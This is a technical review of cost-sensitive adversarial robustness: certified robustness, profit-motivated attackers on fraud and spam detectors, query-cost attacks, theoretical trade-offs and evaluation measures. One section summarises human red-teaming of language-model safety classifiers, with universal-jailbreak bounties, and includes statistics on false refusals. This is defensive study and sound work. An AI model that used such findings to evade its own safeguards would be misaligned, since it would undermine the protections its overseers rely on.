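In the tumour example the two costs are 0.6 and 4, which gives a radius of 0.33. This is smaller than 0.54 because the theorem bounds each cost separately, as if the probability of malignancy could rise for one decision and fall for the other. Bounding the difference between the two costs gives 0.54. With more classes, one such bound for each costly decision would be enough, and harmless changes of decision would not need a bound.

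Nobody appears to have published or tested a certificate of this kind for a classifier with a general cost matrix. The mathematics looks straightforward, but sampling error would be a problem. Wu and colleagues allow for it with Hoeffding's inequality, since average values are not vote counts. For a quantity between 0 and 1, with 2,000 copies and α = 0.001, the inequality gives a margin of 4.2 percentage points. The ImageNet costs put the threshold for a sensitive class at about 2.4%, so no harmless decision could be certified, even if the network gave the sensitive classes zero probability. Certifying one would take about 6,000 copies, or a bound that uses the scores' low variance.

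### Images that may already be altered

Researchers compute these certificates on clean test images whose true class they know. In a hospital or a mail filter, the true class is unknown and someone may have altered the image. Because the set $\Omega_y$ depends on the true class, the certificate of Xin and colleagues is conditional in use. For example, it guarantees that if the image is a cat, no attack within the budget makes the classifier label it a dog.

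Cases the classifier labels harmless matter most. When an attacker successfully hides a tumour, the image is labelled "benign", so a certificate that covers only "malignant" decisions doesn't apply to it. To trust the label, the hospital needs to know that no image within the attack budget of the one it received would have been labelled "malignant". Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that a certificate used after deployment has to cover every original the received image could have come from.

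Convex networks cannot guarantee that a "benign" label is safe from attack, because they have no closed formula for certifying that label. Smoothing can, but it causes more false alarms. With σ = 0.5, an attack budget of 0.5 and a threshold of 1/11, a "benign" label is safe only if the probability of malignancy, averaged over noisy copies of the received image, is below about 1%.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this caution to the decision itself, by choosing the action with the best worst-case value across all the true situations that could have produced the altered input. The method also certifies how far that action can be from the best one. Under the same principle, the smoothed tumour classifier would answer "benign" only when the probability of malignancy was below about 1.1%. Harmless lesions with a probability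 between 1.1% and 9% would all become false alarms, even if no one had attacked them.

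## How is the balance struck where attackers are real?

A perturbation budget limits an attacker by distance. Thieves, spammers and people seeking dangerous information face other limits. They spend money and time, and they give up when an attack no longer pays. Research on such attackers uses the word "cost" for three separate quantities:

- The harm that an error does to the defender, which the cost matrix $C(y \to k)$ lists.
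- The attacker's expense in changing an input from $x$ to $x'$, written $c(x, x')$ here. A thief may have to buy another stolen card, for example.
- The price of a query, which the attacker pays each time they submit an input to see how the classifier responds.

The harm an error does can be out of proportion to the effort an attacker needs to cause it. Some very harmful errors take little effort to cause, while others would take more effort than the attacker's gain would justify.

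### Attackers who want a profit

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) measured an attacker's changes in money instead of distance. They studied tabular data, such as records of card payments, in which each column holds a different kind of value. Nobody can say whether replacing an Android phone with an iPhone is a small change, and a thief is concerned only with what the change costs and what a successful fraud brings in.

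In their model, the attacker submits an altered record only if it fools the classifier and

$$g(x) - c(x, x') \ge \tau$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gain from a successful attack and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. The expense is the total price of the changed columns. The gain stays the same whatever the attacker changes, so each record has its own budget of $g(x) - \tau$.

For card payments, Kireev and colleagues put the price of disguising the device at 10 cents, a new email address at 20 cents and a different type of card at 20 dollars. The thief gains the amount of the payment. Suppose a detector refuses payments with a fraud probability above 50%, and a thief's payment starts at 85%. Disguising the device lowers this to 75%, the new email address then lowers it to 65%, and the new card lowers it to 30%. The thief needs all three changes, which cost 20.30 dollars.

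The thief would lose $5.30 on a $15 payment, so the attack won't happen even though it would fool the detector. The thief would make $179.70 on a $200 payment. A thief who wants at least $50 per attack would ignore every payment below $70.30.

The harm to the bank still matters, because it determines the threshold. With the costs in Elkan's example, the bank should refuse a 200-dollar payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 10%. The altered payment, at 30%, would still be refused, but this threshold would also turn away more honest customers than the 50% threshold Kireev and colleagues used throughout.

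### Training against profitable attacks

PGD works poorly on columns with discrete values, such as card type. Kireev and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the change that lowers the fraud score most per dollar. In the example, it would disguise the device first, which lowers the score by 100 percentage points per dollar, and change the card last, which lowers it by 1.75 points per dollar. On card payments, the median attack found this way cost no more than the cheapest possible one. The average attack cost 1.8 times as much as the cheapest possible one, because a few were far more expensive than necessary.

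Attackers could alter nearly every payment to fool an undefended neural network, at an average profit of 125 dollars. But a high success rate can exaggerate the danger. On a set of Twitter accounts, with each follower valued at a dollar, attackers with a budget of 1,000 dollars succeeded on 80% of accounts, averaged over three kinds of model. When each attack had to at least break even, they succeeded on 22%.

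The greedy search runs the model thousands of times per record, which is too slow for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the attacker make fractional changes during training, so that half a change of card type costs 10 dollars. This makes PGD usable again, and the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\bar c(x,\,x+\delta)\, \le\, \max(g(x)-\tau,\,0)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

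where $\bar c$ is the expense with fractional changes allowed. If τ is 50 dollars, the 15-dollar payment gets a budget of zero and the 200-dollar payment gets 150 dollars. Training then concentrates on the records that are worth attacking.

A much simpler defence is to ignore every column that an attacker can change. Robust training is only worthwhile if it is more accurate than that:

| Dataset | Records | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, changeable columns ignored | Accuracy, random guessing |
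|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts (bot or human) | 3,400 | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card payments (fraud or not) | 600,000 | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans (repaid or not) | 300,000 | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Ignoring those columns barely reduced performance on the Twitter accounts, so Kireev and colleagues trained no other defence on that dataset. On the other two datasets, they compared budgets based on each record's gain with a single budget for all records.

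Training with a single budget of 30 dollars reduced accuracy on card payments so much that ignoring the columns was the better choice. All three changes together cost only 20.30 dollars, so the network had to withstand every combination of them and could learn little from those columns. On home loans, a single budget gave little protection against attackers seeking a profit, and some settings increased their profit.

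Budgets based on gain worked better. They reduced the success and profit of profit-seeking attackers, and they also helped against attackers with a fixed budget. On home loans, training against attackers who wanted at least a million dollars cut the attack success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

The defender has to guess the attacker's costs and gains, which is the weakness of this approach. Underestimating the costs is safe, since a classifier that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher ones, though it may be less accurate. Misjudging the gain is harder to guard against. When Kireev and colleagues let attackers raise the payment amount as well, training for a lower minimum profit no longer gave consistently better protection.

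### Trees that are expensive to evade

Fraud and spam detectors often use tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree classifies an input with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a link passes through more than four web addresses before reaching its destination. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) changed the method for choosing these questions during training.

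A specialist first rates how much it would cost an attacker to raise and to lower each value, as negligible, low, medium or high. The ratings determine how far the attacker can move the value in each direction. For each possible question, the algorithm finds the training inputs that an attacker could push across the threshold and assigns each one to the side that makes the question less useful. It then picks the question that is most useful after these assignments.

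In an example with six inputs, ordinary training picks a threshold that separates the two classes perfectly, but an attacker can push two inputs across it, which leaves four correct. Robust training picks a threshold that gets one input wrong, but the attacker cannot push any across it, so five are correct with or without an attack.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on links posted on Twitter, using 25 features. Spammers can register new domain names cheaply, but servers whose owners tolerate criminal content are expensive. For each model, Chen and colleagues calculated the smallest total change that would evade it, giving more weight to expensive changes:

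| Training | Accuracy | Harmless links flagged | Attacker's expense (relative units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Rated features, small ranges | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Rated features, larger ranges | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Older method, same small range for all features | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Older method, same large range for all features | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

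The main result is a 10.6-fold increase in the attacker's expense, from 0.010 to 0.106. The model with small ranges seems to strike a better balance, since it achieved a 9.9-fold increase with half as many false alarms. The older method raised the expense further but flagged almost 12% of harmless links. The ratings therefore provide protection with fewer false alarms, though the two methods also use different training algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

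This training protects against evasion that is easy for attackers but ignores which errors do the most harm. Chen and colleagues draw the same contrast between their method and that of Zhang and Evans, which weights the classifier's errors rather than changes to its inputs. A spam filter trained this way treats missing a spam link and blocking a legitimate one as equally bad.

The false alarms matter more in use than in the test, where 44% of links were malicious. The reported figures imply that the model with the 10.6-fold increase caught about 97% of the malicious links, and that about 95% of the links it flagged were malicious. If only 1% of links were malicious, the same error rates would mean that about 19% of its flagged links were malicious, compared with 53% for the ordinary model.

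### The price of a query

An attacker without access to a classifier's weights has to learn from its decisions, and some decisions cost the attacker more than others. On a platform that screens images, an upload that the classifier flags may lead to a review or a closed account. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, designed attacks for such unequal prices. An earlier version of the paper, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), defines the total price as

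$$c^* N_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{other}}$$

where $c^*$ is the price of a flagged query relative to any other. If an account lasts for 10 flagged uploads or 2,400 others, $c^*$ is 240.

Most earlier attacks set $c^*$ to 1. Others were designed only to avoid flagged queries, as if the rest were free, and could make a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. At the prices above, the hundred flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the million unflagged ones more than 400. By counting both prices, Salmani and colleagues reduced the change to the image by up to 40% in some settings.

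A platform can make attacks harder by penalising flagged uploads and limiting the total number of uploads. But the penalties also fall on honest users whose uploads it flags by mistake.

### Filters on language models

Developers of large language models use classifiers to stop the models from giving out dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. A miss lets that information through, and a false alarm blocks a harmless request. Attackers write prompts called jailbreaks to get around the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most questions on a subject, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

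In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. A language model generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The answer classifier updates its estimate with each new word or part of a word, so it can stop an answer partway through.

They tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

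Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, separate from the one used in the hours of human testing. In automated tests, the model protected by this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also at Anthropic, compared four systems under human attack. The baseline used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and the second system used a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. The other two add a cheap first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than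 five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Computing cost (baseline = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

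The clearest gain is reduced computation. The third system runs every exchange through a small classifier and passes about 10% of them on to one about three times as large. This takes 43% of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software account for the rest of the savings.

The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already computed while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%.

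The two stages work because a false alarm by the probe wastes some computation, while one by the whole system turns away a user. The first stage can therefore have a much lower threshold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, with a fast topic filter in front of a classifier that needs more computation.

The evidence on misses is weaker. The newest system had one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 queries, compared with one per 53,000 for the baseline. If the two were equally robust, a gap at least this large in the newest system's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different language models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards during the programme.

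The time needed to find an attack is another measure of the attacker's effort. The one vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find, and it was not a universal jailbreak. The second system's single universal jailbreak took 100 hours. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even when participants find no jailbreak, someone who expects to gain more than the reward might find one.

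### When attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 0.38% sounds small, but a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 380,000 harmless ones. At 0.05% it would refuse 50,000. How many refusals are justified depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of exchanges is dangerous, and the filter catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the others, the share of refusals that are correct is

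$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Developers rarely publish π, so the table tries three values and assumes that the filter catches 95% of dangerous exchanges:

| Dangerous exchanges per million | Correct refusals if $f$ = 0.38% | Correct refusals if $f$ = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.025% | 0.19% |

Most of the better filter's refusals are wrong in every row, but it may still be worth using. With 10 dangerous exchanges per million and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it refuses about 53 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. Using it therefore reduces total harm if missing a dangerous exchange does more than 53 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a harmless request, which seems likely for instructions on making weapons. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, a miss would have to do more than 400 times as much harm.

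These averages don't show where to set the threshold, because the last refusals added are the least certain. Suppose a stricter setting catches 97% of dangerous exchanges instead of 95%, but raises false alarms from 0.05% to 0.10%. If 10 exchanges per million are dangerous, then in every five million exchanges the stricter setting stops one more dangerous exchange and refuses 2,500 more harmless requests. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

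For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, then measured the misses. This keeps the rate of false alarms predictable but leaves the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm implicit.

An average refusal rate can also hide a higher rate for some users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If scientific questions made up 1% of traffic and received half of all refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 2.5% for scientific questions.

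## Is the conflict between robustness and low cost unavoidable?

The digit classifier that Zhang and Evans trained for both robustness and error costs still had nearly four times the error cost on ordinary inputs of a cost-sensitive network trained without attacks. It is hard to tell from an experiment whether a better training method could have closed that gap or the data make it impossible to close. Solving a simple model exactly shows what trade-off even the best possible classifier must make between robustness and low cost.

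### Two normal classes

Suppose each input is a single number $x$, such as a measurement taken from a tumour image. Half the inputs are sensitive and follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1. The other half are harmless, with mean −1 and the same variance. The classifier raises an alarm when $x$ is above a threshold $t$. A miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1.

An attacker who can shift any input by up to ε lowers the sensitive ones and raises the harmless ones. This has the same effect as moving the two means to $1-\varepsilon$ and $-1+\varepsilon$. With $\Phi$ again for the standard normal probability, the average cost is

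$$\tfrac12\Big[10\,\Phi(t-1+\varepsilon) + \Phi(-t-1+\varepsilon)\Big]$$

The cost is lowest where a small move of the threshold changes the cost of misses and the cost of false alarms by the same amount:

$$10\,e^{-(t-1+\varepsilon)^2/2} = e^{-(t+1-\varepsilon)^2/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = -\frac{\ln 10}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The best threshold is −1.15 without an attack and −2.30 at ε = 0.5. If the attacker alters only sensitive inputs, as someone hiding a tumour would, only one mean moves. The best threshold is then $-\varepsilon/2 - \ln 10/(2-\varepsilon)$, or −1.79 at ε = 0.5. The average costs are:

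| Threshold | No attack | Sensitive inputs attacked | All inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.15 | 0.359 | 0.527 | 0.618 |
| −1.79 | 0.405 | 0.448 | 0.506 |
| −2.30 | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.495 |
| Always raise the alarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each threshold is best in only one column, and if an attacker altered only some of the inputs, the best threshold would lie somewhere in between. Under a full attack, the threshold of −1.15 does worse than a program that ignores the input. The threshold of −2.30 beats that program by only 1%, and it raises a false alarm for 90% of harmless inputs even when nobody attacks. At this budget, a classifier becomes robust mostly by no longer distinguishing between the classes.

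The threshold moves because an attack can only flip inputs that lie within ε of it. With the threshold at −1.15, flipping these inputs adds 0.259 to the attack-free cost of 0.359. With the threshold at −2.30, few inputs lie within ε, so flipping them adds only 0.041.

The conflict almost disappears when the attack budget is smaller. At ε = 0.1, the best threshold is −1.28, which adds only 0.003 to the everyday cost. The attack still adds about 0.04 with either threshold.

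### Why a better classifier would not help

A rule more complicated than a threshold can't avoid this trade-off, nor can a larger network, more data or more computation. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) solves the same model for inputs of any dimension and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. It proves that for every classifier there is a threshold rule, applied along the line between the two means, that does at least as well both with and without the attack.

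They proved this for unequal class frequencies and equal costs, but with two classes the costs can be folded into the frequencies, as in Elkan's rebalancing of the training data. If a share π of inputs is sensitive, misses have a weight of $\pi c_m$ and false alarms a weight of $(1-\pi)c_f$, and the best threshold is

$$t = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_f}{\pi\,c_m}$$

Unequal costs don't always create a conflict. If one input in 11 is sensitive and a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the two kinds of error carry equal weight, and the best threshold is 0 for every attack budget ε below 1. An attack at ε = 0.5 raises both error rates from 16% to 31%, but the same classifier is best with and without it.

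If only 1% of inputs are sensitive, the threshold moves the other way, from +1.15 without an attack to +2.29 at ε = 0.5. The share of sensitive inputs missed on unaltered data rises from 56% to 90%. A hospital that minimised its worst-case cost in this model would miss more cancers, because at a lower threshold the attacker could cause so many false alarms.

The formula holds for budgets below half the distance between the means. For larger budgets, the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable, and the best classifier assigns every input to the same class. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) has a similar proof for ℓ∞ attackers, again with unequal class frequencies.

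### The earlier debate

The best-known argument that robustness must reduce accuracy comes from Tsipras and colleagues (2019), and it doesn't depend on unequal costs or frequencies. As Dobriban and colleagues describe it, each input has one strong feature that usually matches the class and many weak features that are each only slightly related to the class.

Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and has the right sign 90% of the time. There are also 100 weak features with variance 1 and a mean of +0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other. The weak features together identify the class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.4 turns the weak features of one class into those of the other, which reduces their accuracy to 2.3%. This attacker can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack.

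To be much more than 90% accurate, a classifier has to rely on the weak features when they contradict the strong one, and an attacker can create that contradiction at will. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument applies to any classifier. It doesn't show that real images have such features in these proportions.

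TRADES, a training method from the same year, lets developers adjust the trade-off. It splits the robust error into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the prediction. Training penalises the two parts separately, and the developer sets their relative weight.

### What the benchmarks show

Benchmark results since then suggest that much of the early trade-off came from the methods. The table combines an archived leaderboard of RobustBench, which tracks robust models, with the best CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's 2026 survey. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or very slightly less for TRADES:

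| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best at the end of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in Bunzel's survey, 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

TRADES (2019) raised robust accuracy by nine points over the 2017 network but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two points. Both figures have since risen together. The 2019 losses were therefore not an unavoidable result of the data, although smaller losses may be.

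Some of the improvement came from more training data. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard lists the same large network trained with and without extra images. The extra images raised its robust accuracy from 74.50% to 80.53% and its accuracy on unaltered images from 90.90% to 94.74%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 94.78%. The comparison with the ordinary network favors the robust one, since the ordinary network was smaller and had no extra images.

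The robust accuracy of 75.28% still leaves about a quarter of the images open to attack. People can hardly see changes of this size, so the images probably contain enough information for a classifier to do much better.

### Lower bounds for any classifier

To find out how much of the remaining error is unavoidable, one can look for images that no classifier could protect. Two images of different classes conflict if the attacker can turn both into the same altered image, because any label the classifier assigns to that image is wrong for at least one of the originals.

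With two classes, the classifier with the lowest possible robust cost on a set of images gives up the least costly group of images whose removal leaves no conflict. Suppose one malignant image conflicts with five benign ones, a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Giving up the benign images costs 5 and giving up the malignant one costs 10, so the best classifier protects the malignant image. If all errors cost the same, it gives up the malignant image instead. With 11 benign images in conflict, it gives up the malignant one under either set of costs.

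*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended such bounds beyond simple error counts. Its main theorem applies to any loss that is non-negative and convex in the classifier's probabilities. The expected cost $\sum_k p(k \mid x)\,C(y \to k)$ meets both conditions, so the theorem covers unequal costs with any number of classes, although the paper's worked examples use other losses, such as cross-entropy. A second theorem, which restates the problem from the attacker's side, requires a loss that depends only on the probability of the true class, which excludes most cost matrices.

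For a finite set of images, solving a convex optimization problem gives the bound. The problem becomes very large with many classes, because several images can conflict at once. Considering only conflicts among a few classes at a time makes it manageable and still gives a valid bound, though possibly a lower one.

For photographs, such a bound may explain very little. At a budget of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images conflict only if none of their 3,072 values differ by more than 16 steps out of 255. Pictures of different objects are rarely that similar, so the bound on a test set is probably close to zero. Training may still not produce a classifier that reaches this bound, because the classifier also has to handle images it has never seen.

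### How far the border has to move

Morris and colleagues compared the best decision boundary without an attack with the best one under attack, for two classes and with no restriction on the classifier. If the first boundary is smooth, the second lies within a distance proportional to ε. If the first has corners, the distance is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. These are upper limits, and the boundary may not have to move at all.

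In the two-normal model, the border moves by $1.15\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is roughly proportional to ε for small budgets, as the theorem predicts. The theorem holds for any class frequencies, so for two classes it covers unequal costs in the same way as the threshold formula. But the constant in front of ε depends on the data, and nobody knows its value for tumour images.

Severe conflicts can also come from a classifier that is too simple. Morris and colleagues cite a classification problem, due to Nakkiran, in which every linear classifier satisfies

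$$\text{robust error} + (\text{ordinary error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive γ. A linear classifier with a low ordinary error therefore has a robust error close to 1. Nakkiran's explanation was that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a more complex classifier could have both.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes part of the conflict to the network's last layer, which usually multiplies the image's internal features by a vector of weights for each class. The paper compares this layer with one that picks the class whose average features are nearest to the image's. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, a very small attack could collapse the usual layer's accuracy, while the distance-based layer stayed highly accurate. But distance-based layers have done badly on unaltered images from larger datasets.

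The paper's explanation is that distances change less, in relative terms, than products do. This can't be the full explanation. For features $z$ and a class average $w_k$,

$$\|z - w_k\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot w_k + \|w_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so picking the class with the nearest average gives the same decisions as a standard layer with suitable weights and constants. The difference in robustness must therefore come from the features the network learned with each type of layer, or from an attack that works less well on distances.

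### What more data can and cannot fix

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separated the effect of a limited sample from the effect of the attack. They calculated minimax rates, which describe how quickly the error of the best possible method falls on the least favourable data. The error here is the amount by which the robust error exceeds the lowest possible error without an attack. For $n$ training examples with $d$ values each and an ℓ2 budget $r$, it is of the order of

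$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}} + r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}$$

Here β measures how smoothly the probability of the sensitive class changes with the input, and a higher α means that fewer inputs have a probability near 50%. This form applies when αβ is below 1 and the smoothness is the same in every direction. For higher values of αβ, the second term is proportional to $r$, apart from a logarithm in one borderline case.

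More data shrinks only the first term. With β = 1, α = 1/2 and $d$ = 1, the sum is $n^{-1/2} + r^{3/4}$. For $n$ = 10,000 examples and a budget of $r$ = 0.01, the terms are 0.01 and 0.032, ignoring constant factors. A million examples would reduce the first to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. In the worst case, the second term remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

The conflict remains because there are narrow regions where the more probable class differs from the one around them. A classifier can ignore such a region and misclassify the inputs inside it, or follow the change in class and leave inputs near the region's borders open to attack. Ignoring the narrowest regions is the better choice under attack. A small pocket of malignant cases among benign ones would be such a region, but a high cost for misses would be a reason not to ignore it.

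A method that is as accurate as possible on unaltered data may therefore have to give up some robustness. In the one-dimensional example with $r = n^{-1/2}$, requiring the best ordinary rate raises the robust excess error from about $n^{-3/8}$ to $n^{-1/3}$. With a million examples, this makes the error about 1.8 times as large, though both errors still shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

For images, the first term matters far more, because $d$ is so large. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and β = 1, the two terms are equal, by the formula, at a budget of about 0.99, twice the usual 0.5. This is a rough guide, because the theory assumes that inputs fill the space of possible images, which real photographs don't. Morris and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because their guarantee for finite samples needs about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples in a typical case. At ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples for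 two measurements and $10^{20}$ for ten.

The conflict may be weaker for real data if they depend on only a few underlying factors. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi that a classifier can be nearly optimal both with and without an attack when data have this structure.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a classifier based on their theory, using three measurements of the cell nuclei from each of 569 breast tumours. Averaged over 17 budgets from 0 to 0.08, its error was 6.35%, compared with 6.79% for PGD training and 7.01% for TRADES. In these figures, as in the minimax rates, a missed cancer and a false alarm count equally. With two classes, the rates probably hold for unequal costs too, with different constants and with α measured around the cost threshold instead of 50%, but the paper doesn't prove this.

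### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, folding costs into class frequencies works only if the cost of an error depends on the true class alone. No set of frequencies is equivalent to a cost matrix in which mistaking a cat for a dog costs 10 and mistaking it for a deer costs 1. Of the results above, only the main theorem of García Trillos and García Trillos covers such a matrix.

A third class can also make the best decision rule change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three normally distributed classes in a row, where the outer two each make up 35% of inputs and the middle one 30%. Without an attack, the best classifier assigns an interval around the centre to the middle class. Under attack, the best classifier never chooses that class, because the interval has two borders where an attacker can flip inputs. A slight change in the frequencies can make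 it suddenly assign a whole interval to the middle class again. If the middle class were the sensitive one, a slightly higher cost for missing it would have the same effect as a higher frequency, so a small change to the cost matrix could determine whether the classifier ever predicts the sensitive class.

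## How should the trade-off be measured?

Two developers who count the same errors in the same classifiers can still disagree about which classifier is better if they use different measures. Most developers still use accuracy. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers on two-class classifiers reported accuracy.

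### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | Denominator | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Correct decisions on unaltered inputs | All inputs | Attacks and costs |
| Robust accuracy | Inputs still correct under a stated attack | All inputs | Costs, and attacks nobody tried |
| Average cost, unaltered inputs | The cost of each error | All inputs | Attacks, and the mix of misses and false alarms |
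| Average cost, attacked inputs | The cost of each error under a stated attack | All inputs | Attacks nobody tried, and the mix of errors |
| Cost-sensitive robust error | Inputs without a certificate against every costly error | Inputs for which some error is costly | The size of each cost |
| Certified robust cost | The summed cost of all errors that no certificate excludes | Inputs for which some error is costly | How many of these errors an attacker could really cause |

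Percentages can mislead when their denominators differ. In Zhang and Evans's uniformly trained digit network, 99 of 982 images of a 4 (10.08%) had no certificate against being read as a 9, and 198 of 8,865 images of other digits (2.23%) had none against being read as a 1. The smaller percentage therefore represents twice as many uncertified images.

Zhang and Evans also tested a cost matrix that penalizes only misreading a digit as a higher one. Their definition of robust cost excludes the 9s from the denominator, since no digit is higher, but they list all 10,000 test images. If they divided by that number, the published robust costs of 2.245 and 0.947 are about a tenth too low, though the comparison between the two networks would still hold.

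Attacked cost is a lower bound on the true worst-case cost, and certified robust cost is an upper bound, provided both use the same images, decision rule and attack budget.

### Two models that swap places

Suppose two models classify 1,000 tumour images, of which 100 are malignant:

| Model | Malignant, found | Malignant, missed | Benign, cleared | Benign, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no attack | 70 | 30 | 880 | 20 |
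| B, no attack | 90 | 10 | 780 | 120 |
| A, attacked | 50 | 50 | 800 | 100 |
| B, attacked | 65 | 35 | 500 | 400 |

If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the better model depends on the measure:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.0% | 87.0% | A |
| Average cost, no attack | 0.32 | 0.22 | B |
| Robust accuracy | 85.0% | 56.5% | A |
| Average cost, attacked | 0.60 | 0.75 | A |
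| Malignant images missed under attack | 50% | 35% | B |

The last row resembles a cost-sensitive robust error that counts only misses. B scores better on it because the measure excludes the 400 benign images that B flags under attack.

Published classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can also differ widely in the errors they make. On the skin lesions tested by Xin and colleagues, one uniformly trained network had an accuracy of 83.1% and detected 0.8% of the malignant lesions. Their own network had an accuracy of 83.2% and detected 41.3% of them.

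### When only some inputs are attacked

Model B is cheaper without an attack and model A is cheaper under one, so the choice depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that attackers alter, the overall average is

$$\text{cost}(\pi) = (1-\pi)\times\text{clean cost} + \pi\times\text{attacked cost}$$

The two models break even at π = 0.4. B is cheaper if attacks are rarer than that.

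The same calculation applies to the model with two normal classes, where the best threshold was −1.15 without an attack and −2.30 when an attacker shifts every input by 0.5. These two thresholds break even at about π = 0.44, but a threshold between them does better:

| Share attacked | Cost at −1.15 | Cost at −2.30 | Best threshold | Cost at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.385 | 0.458 | −1.24 | 0.383 |
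| 44% | 0.472 | 0.472 | −1.57 | 0.445 |
| 70% | 0.540 | 0.483 | −1.86 | 0.476 |

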